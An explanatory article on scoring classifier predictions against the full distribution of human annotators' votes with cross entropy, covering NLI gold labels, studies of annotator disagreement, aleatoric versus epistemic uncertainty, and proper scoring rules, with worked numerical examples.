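# Scoring model predictions against the spread of human labels with cross entropy

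## What does a benchmark hide when it keeps one label per item?

A classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns a text or an image a label from a fixed list. Researchers compare classifiers on benchmarks, which are shared collections of test items that people, called annotators, have already labeled. Annotators often disagree about an item. Researchers usually settle on one label per item and count how often a model matches it. Less often, they keep every annotator's vote and measure how closely the model's probabilities for the labels match the distribution of votes. A common score for this is cross entropy, which gets worse as the model puts less probability on the labels that annotators chose.

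### From votes to a gold label

In natural language inference (NLI), an annotator reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and picks one of three labels: entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if the premise rules it out, and neutral if neither holds. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, one of the first large datasets for the task. Crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote three new sentences, one to fit each label. For each of about a tenth of the resulting pairs, four more workers picked a label, which made five votes with the original writer's label. Any label with at least three votes became the gold label, the single label that a benchmark treats as correct. A model's accuracy is the share of items on which its top label equals the gold label.

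All five votes matched on 58% of these pairs. On about 2%, no label received three votes, and Bowman and colleagues left those pairs out of training and evaluation. The remaining 40% or so have a gold label that at least one of the five annotators voted against. For example, one pair in the development set consists of "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella" and "A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella". Three annotators chose neutral, one chose entailment and one chose contradiction. The gold label is neutral, and the other two votes don't affect accuracy.

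*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017) introduced a successor, MultiNLI, to cover more genres of writing and speech. The paper kept the same rule and advised users to skip items without a three-vote majority. *Lost in Inference* (2024), a study of large language models on NLI, still skipped them, so the score excludes the most evenly split items.

Other fields settle disputes differently, sometimes by having another person, an adjudicator, decide. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025) surveyed 135 hate speech datasets and found that most reduce several annotations to one label. The makers of 48 datasets used a simple majority rule, those of 27 brought in annotators from outside the original pool, those of eight held meetings to resolve disagreements, and those of nine discarded the disputed items.

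### Two items with the same gold label

A benchmark that keeps only the majority label for each item, called the gold label, hides how much annotators disagreed. In one invented NLI item, the premise is "A man in a white apron stands behind a counter stacked with bread" and the hypothesis is "The man works in a bakery". Of ten annotators, six choose entailment, three choose neutral (he might have a market stall, or be helping a friend), and one chooses contradiction, perhaps picturing a supermarket. The annotation histogram is the share of an item's votes that went to each label, here 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A second item has the premise "Two women are eating soup at a kitchen table" and the hypothesis "Two people are eating". All ten annotators choose entailment, so the histogram is 1, 0, 0. Both items get the gold label entailment.

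Entropy puts a number on the difference. It measures how spread out a distribution is. For a histogram with share p_c on label c, the formula is

H(p) = −Σ p_c log p_c,

where the sum runs over the labels and a label without votes adds nothing. The soup item has entropy 0. With natural logarithms, the bakery item has 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 ≈ 0.90. The most that three labels allow is log 3 ≈ 1.10, for an even three-way split, so the bakery item is a good deal nearer to an even split than to agreement. (In base 2 the same item has entropy 1.30 out of a possible 1.58. Papers differ in the base they use, so it is safest to compare entropies only within one paper.)

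A classifier usually computes numbers of the same form. Its model distribution is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible labels, and accuracy looks only at which one is largest. Here are three made-up models on the bakery item:

| Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Top label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | entailment | right |
| 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | entailment | right |
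| 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.15 | neutral | wrong |

The first model reproduces the histogram exactly and the second is nearly certain, yet both score one point. The third scores zero, although its probabilities are closer to the votes than the second model's, differing from the histogram by a total of 0.40 rather than 0.76. The second model's confidence would make it the best of the three on the soup item, but accuracy cannot show whether a model is confident on the right items.

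Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) go further in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, writing that judging models on gold-label accuracy alone penalises honest uncertainty. Strictly, accuracy gives the first model above no credit for its uncertainty, but doesn't penalise it. This is a weaker complaint, though still a serious one for anyone who wants to use the probabilities.

### Two reasons to be unsure

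A model can be unsure about a label for two reasons. One is aleatoric uncertainty, which remains however much data the model is trained on, because the item doesn't contain enough information to settle the label. The bakery premise, for example, leaves out who employs the man, and a million more training sentences would not supply that information. Even a model that predicted the exact share of people who choose each label for this item could not be sure which label the next annotator would pick.

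Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in a model's or person's knowledge, and more information would reduce it. Suppose the premise is "A woman is tuning her sarangi" and the hypothesis is "A woman has a musical instrument". A model whose training data rarely included the word "sarangi" may split its probability between entailment and neutral. Training it on a few articles about Indian classical music would resolve this uncertainty.

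Annotators can also be uncertain because they lack knowledge. Someone who has never heard of a sarangi may well vote neutral, and in the histogram that vote looks the same as one from a person who noticed a real gap in the premise. A histogram therefore mixes the two kinds of uncertainty, along with simple mistakes. Researchers also use the terms differently. Singh and colleagues write of "epistemic uncertainty" in data on which expert annotators persistently disagree, but much of that uncertainty would be aleatoric under the definitions above.

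### How much of a gold label is luck?

The ten votes on the bakery item are only a sample. Behind them is the population label distribution, the shares that would result if everyone in the relevant population labelled the item. With few votes, the gold label can miss even the population's favourite. Say that 60% of people would choose label A and 40% label B, and that five annotators come from that population at random. B becomes the gold label if three, four or five of them vote for it:

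P(B wins) = 10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ = 0.230 + 0.077 + 0.010 ≈ 0.32.

When people split 60% to 40% on an item, a majority vote of five annotators picks the less popular label about a third of the time. The benchmark then marks a model wrong for giving the more popular answer. Adding annotators reduces these errors slowly, and with 25 the vote still picks the less popular label about 15% of the time. Such errors are rare on lopsided items. At a 90% to 10% split, five annotators pick the less popular label less than 1% of the time.

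The same calculation works for three labels. If the population splits 60-30-10 on the bakery item, the gold label from a panel of five will be entailment 68% of the time, neutral 16% and contradiction about 1%. In the remaining 15% of cases, the votes split two, two and one, and the item drops out of the test under SNLI's rule.

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, took development items from SNLI and MultiNLI whose gold label had won exactly three of five votes, and collected 100 new votes on each. The majority label changed on 25% of the 1,514 SNLI items and 32% of the 1,599 MultiNLI items.

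Those rates reflect more than luck. Nie and colleagues deliberately picked the items with the closest original votes, and their new votes came from a far larger crowd with its own instructions and screening tests. One item describes a woman sitting on a bench with headphones on, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. The original five annotators voted three to two for entailment, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose neutral. If 93% of people favour neutral, five random annotators would produce a majority for entailment about three times in a thousand, so the two crowds probably read the task differently. The original five votes were also not all random draws, since one came from the person who had written the hypothesis to fit a given label.

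Even when five annotators agree on a label, the wider population may not. In a pilot, Nie and colleagues gathered 50 new votes on each of 100 SNLI items where the first five annotators had all agreed. The average entropy of the new votes was 0.31, much lower than the 0.80 for the contested SNLI items, but some people still disagreed.

### From removing disagreement to keeping it

For a long time, most dataset builders saw disagreement between annotators as a defect. They measured how often annotators agreed, took high agreement as evidence of quality, and added instructions wherever annotators kept disagreeing. But according to Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, some researchers recognised more than twenty years ago that a single correct reading is only a convenient idealisation.

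*Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) was an early, blunt attack on keeping one label per item. Aroyo and Welty asked people which medical relation a sentence expresses between two terms. One sentence says that patients with severe renal failure who receive gadolinium agents show signs of a certain disease. Some annotators called the relation "cause" and others "side effect", and both readings look reasonable. The paper lists seven "myths" of annotation, including that every example has one correct interpretation and that detailed guidelines help. In Aroyo and Welty's experience, more precise guidelines removed disagreement by forcing people into choices they might not believe in, and did not improve the quality of the data.

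Aroyo and Welty's alternative was to store, for each sentence, a row of counts showing how many workers had picked each relation. One row has all 13 votes on a single relation, while another has 13 votes spread over six. Workers could pick more than one relation, so these rows are not quite histograms in the sense used here, but they also show how the workers' judgments were spread. Aroyo and Welty used them to find vague sentences and careless workers as well. They based this approach on the claim that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative, but the counts are useful whether or not one accepts that claim.

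By 2021 several researchers were training models on disagreement, but they still mostly tested those models against gold labels. Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021) objected to this in *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*. They traced disagreement to differences between annotators, ambiguity in the item, and the circumstances of the moment, since the same person may answer differently on another day. They noted that machine translation researchers had long accepted more than one correct output, and saw no reason to treat classification differently. They proposed comparing the model distribution with the full distribution of human labels, for instance by cross entropy.

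Others had suggested the opposite fix, testing only on items where annotators agree. This removes most of the luck from the gold label, but it also removes the bakery item. Basile and colleagues argued that the cleaner scores would make the task look easier than it is.

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, gave the subject its current name, human label variation, meaning differences between annotators' labels that may be well founded. Plank preferred "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the competing views cannot all be right, but many items have two plausible labels. Slips of attention do not count as variation. The two are hard to tell apart, although re-annotation studies have found that much of the spread recurs with new annotators. Plank still thought gold labels made sense for questions on which people overwhelmingly agree, such as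 whether a picture contains a bird. For other questions, Plank asked dataset builders to release each annotator's label, even if only for a small part of the data.

Nobody seems to have counted directly how many datasets now release their individual votes. The nearest figures come from *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from papers at the main conferences in natural language processing. Among the 1,901 tasks from 2022 to 2025, only 11 (0.6%) handled disagreement by keeping a distribution of labels, 12% used a majority vote, and for 76% the audit recorded no method of resolving disagreement. The share that kept a distribution was 0.4% for 2018 to 2021, so these figures show little effect from Plank's appeal. They do understate how many votes are available, because a team can publish both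 a majority label and the votes behind it. SNLI, for example, includes all five votes for its development and test items.

Other evidence also suggests that keeping separate votes is a minority practice, though a growing one. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, reviewed 346 papers from 2020 to 2025 and concluded that the assumption of a single truth still prevails. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, report that a shortage of datasets with separate votes long held back research, but that more have come out since 2024. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) brings together 46 such datasets in English, the largest cleaned collection its authors know of. Singh and colleagues still call such data scarce and blame a circular habit, in which researchers collect one label per item because their training pipelines are built for one, and the pipelines are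 built that way because researchers collect one. They concede that cost matters too, since researchers must pay for every extra vote.

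## Is annotator disagreement real uncertainty or annotation error?

An annotation histogram mixes well-founded votes with mistakes. Suppose 40 of 100 annotators choose neutral. Predicting that share is useful if they noticed a real gap in the premise, but it reproduces their mistakes if they read carelessly. The simplest check is to ask more people and see whether they split the same way.

### Do new raters split the same way?

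For *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), Pavlick and Kwiatkowski took about 100 sentence pairs from each of five NLI datasets and showed each pair to 50 people. Raters moved a slider from −50 (the hypothesis is definitely false) to 50 (definitely true), using the midpoint when the premise left the hypothesis open. Removing unreliable workers and pairs with too few ratings left 496 pairs, with an average of 39 ratings each. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also rescaled each worker's ratings, because some people use the ends of a slider more than others.

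They then set aside ten ratings per pair and fitted two models to the rest. One was a single Gaussian, or bell curve, which is what the ratings should look like if there is one true answer and people miss it by random amounts. The other was a mixture, which could use several bell curves if that fit the ratings better. The better model is the one that gives the ten unseen ratings a higher probability.

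Unseen ratings help show whether a split among raters is real. Suppose that, for an invented pair, 60% of raters cluster around +1 on the rescaled slider and 40% around −1, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in each cluster. The best single curve peaks at 0.2, where almost nobody put the slider. A mixture of two narrow curves gives a typical new rating about 1.7 times the probability density, or roughly 250 times over ten ratings. But if the second cluster appeared only because of who was in the first batch, new raters would not put the slider there, and the mixture would do worse than the single curve.

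The single-peak model and the mixture did equally well on most of the real pairs, so one peak was enough for those. Where they differed, the mixture nearly always did better. On about 20% of the pairs, a second curve had more than a fifth of the weight, and few pairs needed a third curve. In one of the split pairs, annotators disagreed about whether swatting something has to be forceful.

This rules out purely random scatter as the explanation for those pairs, but not mistakes that raters share. If a fifth of raters misread a sentence in the same way, they would form a second cluster that would show up again in the next batch. Two bell curves can also fit better than one when the distribution is lopsided but has only one peak. So the 20% is the share of pairs with a repeatable pattern, and some of those pairs may still have only one defensible reading.

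Nie and colleagues kept the ordinary labels when they collected 100 votes per item. Besides the contested SNLI and MNLI items, their dataset, ChaosNLI, covers the 1,532 development items of αNLI, in which annotators choose which of two events better explains how a story ended. The 464,500 votes came from crowd workers, and Nie and colleagues couldn't use low agreement to detect careless ones because disagreement was what they wanted to measure. They collected easy items on which more than 95% of 50 people had agreed. Workers had to get five of these right to enter and then pass a training round, and about one in ten of their later items was a hidden check. About 40% of workers failed the entry test for the NLI items, and Nie and colleagues blocked another 14% later. The remaining workers' accuracy on the easy items levelled off at around 92%.

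If annotators slip 8% of the time and spread their slips evenly, an item with one clear answer gets about 92 of 100 votes for that answer and four for each of the others. One MNLI item in ChaosNLI has a split of 94, 5 and 1, so its disagreement could come entirely from slips. In another item, a person is gliding with a huge parachute and the hypothesis is that the person is falling to safety. For that item, 50 annotators chose entailment and 50 chose neutral. Slips would have to be several times more common than on the easy items to produce such an even split.

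In SNLI and MNLI, these votes overturned gold labels only on contested items, which are a minority. The known changes affect 3.8% of the full SNLI development set and 5.1% of the full MNLI development set, each of which has about 10,000 items. In αNLI, where each item originally had one label, the new majority differed from that label on 11% of the items.

### Does more information settle the matter?

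Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether people disagree only because short sentences leave out details that each reader fills in differently, and found that raters disagreed more when they had more context. The test used sentences from Wikipedia in which one word had been swapped for a related one. Raters judged the inference from the two words alone, from the two sentences, or with a whole paragraph as the premise. The variance of their ratings rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski suspect that most people share a standard meaning for a word on its own, while a paragraph gives them more to reason about.

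They also cautioned that long texts take more mental effort, so ratings may scatter more even if people interpret the text no more differently than before. They replied that tired raters should widen a single peak without creating a second one, and that the mixture's advantage over the single curve had grown too. That argument works for the step from words to sentences, where the advantage rose from 0.11 to 0.21. It works less well for the step from sentences to paragraphs, where the variance rose most but the advantage barely changed, reaching 0.22. Mental load could explain much of that last rise in variance.

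*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) tested another kind of added information, the photos that SNLI's premises were written to caption. The same five people judged each of 225 pairs that SNLI labels neutral twice, first with the caption and later with the photo in its place. Each time they gave a label, a reason and a confidence score from 1 to 6. Average disagreement did not fall with the photos, even though a photo shows things that its caption omits. Average entropy went from 0.47 to 0.54, an increase small enough to be chance. Disagreement fell on 63 pairs and rose on 85.

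The photos helped more than those totals suggest. With captions, all five people already agreed on 105 of the pairs, so disagreement on those could not fall. Of the 120 pairs with some disagreement, the photo reduced it on 63. With five votes per version, some of the increases and decreases are luck. Extra information does settle some questions, but it also gives people new details to interpret differently.

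The confidence scores are evidence that annotators weren't just guessing. Average confidence was about 4.7 on pairs where annotators split three to two, compared with 5.4 on unanimous pairs. People can be confident and wrong, but most of those who disagreed seem to have thought they had a good reason.

Votes can also hide differences in reasoning. Riedler and colleagues compared 850 pairs of explanations, and in 157 the annotator kept the same label for the photo but changed the reason. Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023), in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, had already found different annotators choosing the same label for different reasons.

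### Labels that annotators take back

Annotators' explanations can also help find errors. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four trained annotators labeled 500 MNLI items from ChaosNLI. They could give an item more than one label and wrote a sentence to justify each. At least a month later, they saw all the explanations without names, including their own, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. A label counted as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

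By this standard, 129 of the 878 labels (14.7%) were errors. The annotators also did not uphold 221 of their 1,933 explanations (11.4%). Most of the variation remained. The average item had 1.76 different labels before the second round and 1.50 after it, so errors made up about a third of the labels beyond the first on each item. These items were already contested, so the error rate for a whole benchmark could be quite different.

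The answer also depends on who judges the labels. If a label counts only when at least two of the other three annotators accept an explanation for it, the average drops to 1.28 labels per item, which removes nearly two thirds of the extra labels. Annotators' judgments of their own labels can conflict with their colleagues' judgments. In one item, the premise is that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose contradiction and later rejected their own explanation, but two of the other three accepted it. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count this label as an error, but the annotator could equally have changed their mind after reading a colleague's better argument.

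Of the 100 VariErr labels with the fewest votes in ChaosNLI, 35 were errors. That is more than twice the overall rate, but most of these labels still had at least one annotator who defended them, so deleting the small bars of a histogram would also remove labels that aren't errors. Few datasets have a second round of annotation, and researchers don't always use it when it exists. Leonardelli and colleagues used only VariErr's first-round labels in their 2025 competition on learning from disagreement, so its target histograms include votes that the annotators later withdrew.

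Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed the VariErr judgments with methods that psychologists use to study test scores, to find what determines whether one annotator accepts another's explanation. On the scale of their statistical model, differences between judges had a standard deviation of 1.08, differences between items 0.97, and particular pairings of author and judge 0.48. The last figure reflects that some annotators regularly accepted each other's reasoning, a pattern that momentary lapses would not produce. Chew and colleagues conclude that the data fit several stable interpretations better than one shared truth. They add that two people might agree because they use the same shortcut or had the same training, so the pattern supports legitimate variation but does not prove it. The data also come from only four annotators, very few for estimating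 how much people differ.

### Do people agree with themselves?

A more direct test is to have the same person label an item twice. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 crowd workers label 50 contested items for each of four language tasks, then label them again two weeks later. Overall, people repeated their own label 74.2% of the time. On NLI, they did so 72.6% of the time, while two different people agreed 58.6% of the time.

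In the NLI data, votes from two different people differed 41.4% of the time, and two votes from the same person differed 27.4% of the time. If the second vote was independent of the first, about two thirds of the disagreement (27.4 points out of 41.4) would remain even if everyone had the same leanings, and the other third comes from lasting differences between people. If some people remembered their first answer, the true within-person share is larger than this estimate. These fractions may not hold elsewhere, because the sample is small and Abercrombie and colleagues chose the items because people disagreed on them.

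Annotators who give an item a different label the second time have not necessarily made a mistake. Someone who is split 60–40 between two labels, and chooses each with that probability, will give two different answers 48% of the time. Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to distinguish the causes of disagreement by comparing how often annotators agree with each other and how often they repeat their own labels. They expected items to be matters of perspective if people disagree with each other but repeat their own labels, and to be ambiguous, difficult or badly labelled if people also change their own labels. To check this, two researchers sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward. Their categories did not predict the agreement rates, and the two researchers often disagreed about which category an item belonged in.

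How consistently annotators repeat their own labels depends heavily on the task. In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026), annotators tagged errors in Italian descriptions of video clips and later tagged some of them again. Their self-agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.66 for English-sounding phrasing but 0.19 for missing names. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters compared pairs of chatbot answers on a five-point scale, and their scores changed by no more than a third of a point on average.

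Annotators' ratings can also become more alike with practice. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rated how subjective texts were and later rated some of them again. Their second ratings correlated with each other at 0.68, which was higher than the correlation between either annotator's first and second ratings. Some of this was expected because the repeated texts included ones chosen for large initial disagreements, but the annotators may also have come to share an understanding of the scale.

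### Where disagreement comes from

Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, looked for causes in the items themselves. They read 510 MNLI items, most of them from ChaosNLI, and found ten sources of disagreement, which they grouped under unclear sentence meaning, incomplete instructions and annotator behaviour. Their examples, together with the studies of repeated judgments, suggest five broad sources:

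| Source | Example | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous item | Does a stadium that holds 40,000 "hold many people"? | More context, sometimes |
| Differing standards | Does a hypothesis still follow if it adds "said the report"? | Stricter instructions |
| Missing knowledge | An annotator doesn't know that a sarangi is an instrument | An explanation, or a better-informed annotator |
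| Slips | An annotator clicks the wrong label | A second look |
| Self-contradiction | An annotator picks another label two weeks later | Clearer items or instructions, if the annotator was torn |

The "said the report" item shows how widely people can share a loose standard. The premise gives the share of a hospital company's beds that are empty and mentions no report, so strictly the hypothesis doesn't follow, but 97 of the 100 ChaosNLI annotators chose entailment. In another item, annotators judged whether the question "What is the place of virtue?" follows from the question "Where is art?", and 59 chose neutral while 40 chose contradiction. Questions are neither true nor false, and the instructions didn't cover them, so the split is weak evidence about what either sentence means.

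Xu and Jurgens also distinguish systematic from random variation, which determines what a model can learn. Annotators' standards tend to be systematic, because each person applies the same ones from item to item. Slips are closer to random, although long or confusing sentences probably cause more of them.

### Which disagreement is aleatoric?

Whether disagreement is aleatoric, meaning that more training data would not remove it, depends on what the model has to predict. If the target is the next annotator's vote, even slips are aleatoric, because nothing in the item shows who will be distracted. Annotators' ignorance of sarangis is too, because even a model that has learned the word can't predict whether the next annotator knows it. If the target is the label a careful, well-informed reader would choose, slips and ignorance no longer count. Ambiguous items still cause aleatoric disagreement,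 as do annotators who contradict themselves because they are torn between labels. Differing standards do so only if nobody specifies which standard the reader should apply.

A more basic objection is that whether uncertainty is "irreducible" depends on the model's inputs. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives the example of two classes that overlap when a model sees one feature but separate completely when it also sees a second. With annotators, the missing feature can be the annotator's identity. If the division of the NLI disagreement above is about right, a model that knew each annotator's habits could predict up to a third of that disagreement, which would then no longer be aleatoric. Riedler's photos had a similar effect on some items.

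The label definitions matter as much as the inputs. According to *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (2023), variation that comes from annotation guidelines is a property of the data, and such uncertainty is usually called irreducible, yet rewriting the guidelines can reduce it. Telling annotators to reject every added detail would presumably move most votes on the "said the report" item to neutral. But this would change the question, so the new agreement would not show that the 97 people had made a mistake.

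Epistemic uncertainty can also persist however many labels are collected. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that no amount of data from the usual source will remove some kinds of ignorance, while a single example from elsewhere can. If nobody in a pool of annotators has heard of a sarangi, a thousand more votes from that pool will reproduce the same histogram, but one person who plays the instrument could explain what is wrong with the labels. This limits what the first experiments can prove. When new raters split as the old ones did, the split is not random noise, but it may still come from something neither group knew.

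Some researchers nevertheless treat disagreement as aleatoric from the start. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), for example, uses annotator disagreement to train a model's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. Evidence from images of faces suggests that disagreement matches aleatoric uncertainty less closely than this assumes. In *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026), a model separately estimated the aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty about which emotion a face shows. Annotator disagreement had a correlation of 0.66 with the aleatoric estimate and 0.59 with the epistemic one. Either the model failed to separate the two kinds cleanly, or its epistemic uncertainty really is higher for the faces that people disagree about.

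## How does cross entropy score a model against annotators' votes?

Cross entropy scores a model only by how much probability it put on the labels that annotators picked. It gives every vote the same weight, whether the annotator made a mistake or had good reason for a minority reading.

On the bakery item, six of ten annotators chose entailment, three chose neutral and one chose contradiction. Suppose model A gives these labels probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and model B gives them 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10. Both models give entailment the highest probability, so both count as correct against the gold label.

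### Scoring one vote at a time

For a single vote, the model's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the label that the annotator chose. With natural logarithms, a probability of 1 costs nothing, 0.5 costs 0.69, 0.1 costs 2.30 and 0.01 costs 4.61. Here are the penalties for the two models:

| Label | Votes | A's probability | A's penalty per vote | B's probability | B's penalty per vote |
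|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 6 | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.55 | 0.598 |
| Neutral | 3 | 0.08 | 2.526 | 0.35 | 1.050 |
| Contradiction | 1 | 0.02 | 3.912 | 0.10 | 2.303 |

Model A's ten penalties add up to 12.12, or 1.21 per vote. Model B's add up to 9.04, or 0.90 per vote. Model A's penalties are smaller than Model B's on the six entailment votes but much larger on the other four.

The same sum works for any item. If n annotators vote and n_k of them choose label k, the average penalty is −(1/n) Σ n_k log q_k, where q_k is the model's probability for label k. But n_k/n is just the label's share of the histogram, p_k, so the average penalty is

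H(p, q) = −Σ p_k log q_k.

The cross entropy H(p, q) of the model distribution q against the annotation histogram p equals the model's average penalty across the individual annotators' votes, provided the model gives the same probabilities whoever is voting. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, prove the equivalent result for random draws, that the model's expected penalty on a vote drawn at random from the histogram is H(p, q). They call the measure "soft NLL", short for negative log-likelihood, while other papers call it soft cross entropy or log loss.

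Likelihood also explains why the penalty is a logarithm. If the ten votes are independent, the probability of getting them in a given order is the product of their individual probabilities. Under model A, that product is 0.9⁶ × 0.08³ × 0.02, or about 5 in a million. Under model B it is about 119 in a million, 22 times as high. Taking the logarithm of each product turns it into a sum, and dividing that sum by −10 gives the model's cross entropy. On a fixed set of votes, the model with the lowest cross entropy is therefore always the one that makes the votes most probable.

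### When all the votes agree

If every annotator chooses the same label, that label's share is 1 and the others are 0. The sum then reduces to −log q for the chosen label, which is the loss most classifiers minimise in training. The appendix of *Crowd-Calibrator* (2024), a study of annotator disagreement in subjective tasks, gives both versions of the formula, which differ only in whether the target is the annotators' distribution or a single label.

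On the gold label alone, model A has a cross entropy of 0.11 and model B has 0.60, so A looks much better. Against all ten votes, B is better, with 0.90 to A's 1.21. Neither model's predictions have changed, and the two models have equal accuracy in both cases.

Model A's confidence would help it on a clearer item. If the share of entailment votes rises while the remaining votes still split three to one between neutral and contradiction, A overtakes B once entailment has about 75% of the votes. A model that was always as confident as A would do well on a benchmark made mostly of easy items, even with the full histograms as targets, and would score worse than a less confident model only on the contested items.

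Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) reached the same formula in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*. They collected about 50 judgments on each of 10,000 small photos and asked what a classifier's expected loss would be on labels that people have yet to give. That expected loss is the cross entropy between the human distribution and the model's. The most common label fully represents the human distribution only if nobody would ever choose a different one.

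Any classifier that outputs probabilities can be scored with cross entropy, whatever labels it was trained on. *Leveraging Annotator Disagreement for Text Classification* (2024) describes such a comparison as impossible between a model trained on several labels per item and a baseline trained on majority labels, because their outputs have different formats. The paper instead uses a survey that asked people which model's output they found more reasonable. But for that survey, the baseline also produced a probability distribution, which cross entropy could have scored. The survey also measures people's preferences rather than the match with annotators' votes, and people may prefer an output that matches the votes badly.

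### The part no model can avoid

Even a model that reproduced the bakery histogram exactly would score 0.898, which is the histogram's entropy. To see why, write each penalty −log q_k as −log p_k + log(p_k/q_k) and average over the votes:

H(p, q) = −Σ p_k log p_k + Σ p_k log(p_k/q_k) = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

The first part, H(p), is the entropy of the histogram. It depends only on the annotators' votes, so it is the same for every model. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the amount added to a model's score because its probabilities differ from the vote shares. On the bakery item, A's score is 0.898 + 0.314 and B's is 0.898 + 0.006, so nearly all of B's score comes from the annotators' disagreement.

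The KL divergence describes the item as a whole, and its individual terms are hard to interpret. For model B, the terms are 0.052 for entailment, −0.046 for neutral and zero for contradiction. The neutral term is negative because B gave neutral more probability than its share of the votes, not because B did better than perfectly on that label. The extra probability came from entailment.

The KL divergence can never be negative overall, and it is zero only when q = p. The proof needs one fact about natural logarithms, that log x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Summing over the labels that received votes,

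−KL(p‖q) = Σ p_k log(q_k/p_k) ≤ Σ p_k (q_k/p_k − 1) = Σ q_k − Σ p_k ≤ 0.

The last step holds because the vote shares add up to 1 and the model's probabilities for the labels with votes add up to at most 1. The whole expression equals zero only if q_k equals p_k for every label with votes. Those probabilities then add up to 1, so all other labels have probability zero. The histogram is therefore the only model distribution with the lowest possible score.

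### Proper scoring rules

Statisticians had studied this property long before anyone applied it to annotators. A scoring rule is a formula that takes a forecast and the outcome and returns a score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005; journal version 2007), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the general idea back at least to 1952. A rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. It is strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse expected score. Lindgren (2026), in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, says a proper score does not reward cheating, meaning that a forecaster gains nothing on average by overstating or understating the uncertainty.

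The proof above shows that the logarithmic penalty is strictly proper. Two simpler rules are not strictly proper, and they fail in different ways on the bakery item.

Accuracy gives a model one point whenever its top label matches a randomly chosen annotator's vote. If 60% of annotators voted for entailment, every model whose top label is entailment has an expected score of 0.6, whether its probability for entailment is 0.55 or 0.99. Gneiting and Raftery call this rule proper but not strictly proper, because honest probabilities get the best expected score but other probabilities can get the same score.

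The other, the linear score, gives a model as many points as the probability it put on the label the annotator chose. This score is improper, because a model can raise its expected score by exaggerating the probability of the most popular label. A model that reports the exact histogram has an expected score of 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46, while one that puts all its probability on entailment has an expected score of 0.60. Model A would beat model B, 0.57 to 0.45.

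The Brier score, which uses squared differences between probabilities, is also a strictly proper rule. The logarithmic score differs in that the penalty for a vote depends only on the probability of the label that the annotator chose. For example, if all the votes go to entailment, a model with probabilities of 0.90, 0.10 and 0 gets the same logarithmic score as one with 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, while the Brier score favours the second. Some statisticians think that only the probability of what happened should matter, but Gneiting and Raftery note that many atmospheric scientists disagree, since a forecast that narrowly misses may deserve some credit.

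Cross entropy is strictly proper, but that doesn't make the votes worth predicting, because a model gets the best expected score only if it also predicts the annotators' mistakes. With few annotators, a model can score worse for matching the population more closely than the histogram of votes does.

### Why the direction matters

Cross entropy is not symmetric. *Soft metrics for evaluation with disagreements* (Rizzi, Leonardelli and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two labels. If the votes split 83% to 17% and the model predicts 50–50, the score is 0.69. If the votes split 50–50 and the model predicts 83% to 17%, the score is 0.98. This asymmetry makes sense when the goal is to predict the votes. In the first case, every vote incurs the same moderate penalty, while in the second, half the votes go to a label that the model gave a probability of only 17%.

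Swapping p and q in the formula for a single item changes which prediction scores best. The reversed cross entropy, H(q, p), equals H(q) + KL(q‖p). It includes the model's own entropy, so a model can lower its score by being more confident. On the bakery item, H(q, p) is 0.60 for model A and 0.93 for model B, so the overconfident model A ranks first. A model that reproduces the histogram gets 0.90, but one that puts all its probability on entailment gets 0.51, the lowest possible value. Passing the two distributions to a program in the wrong order would therefore reward the overconfidence that the measure is meant to expose.

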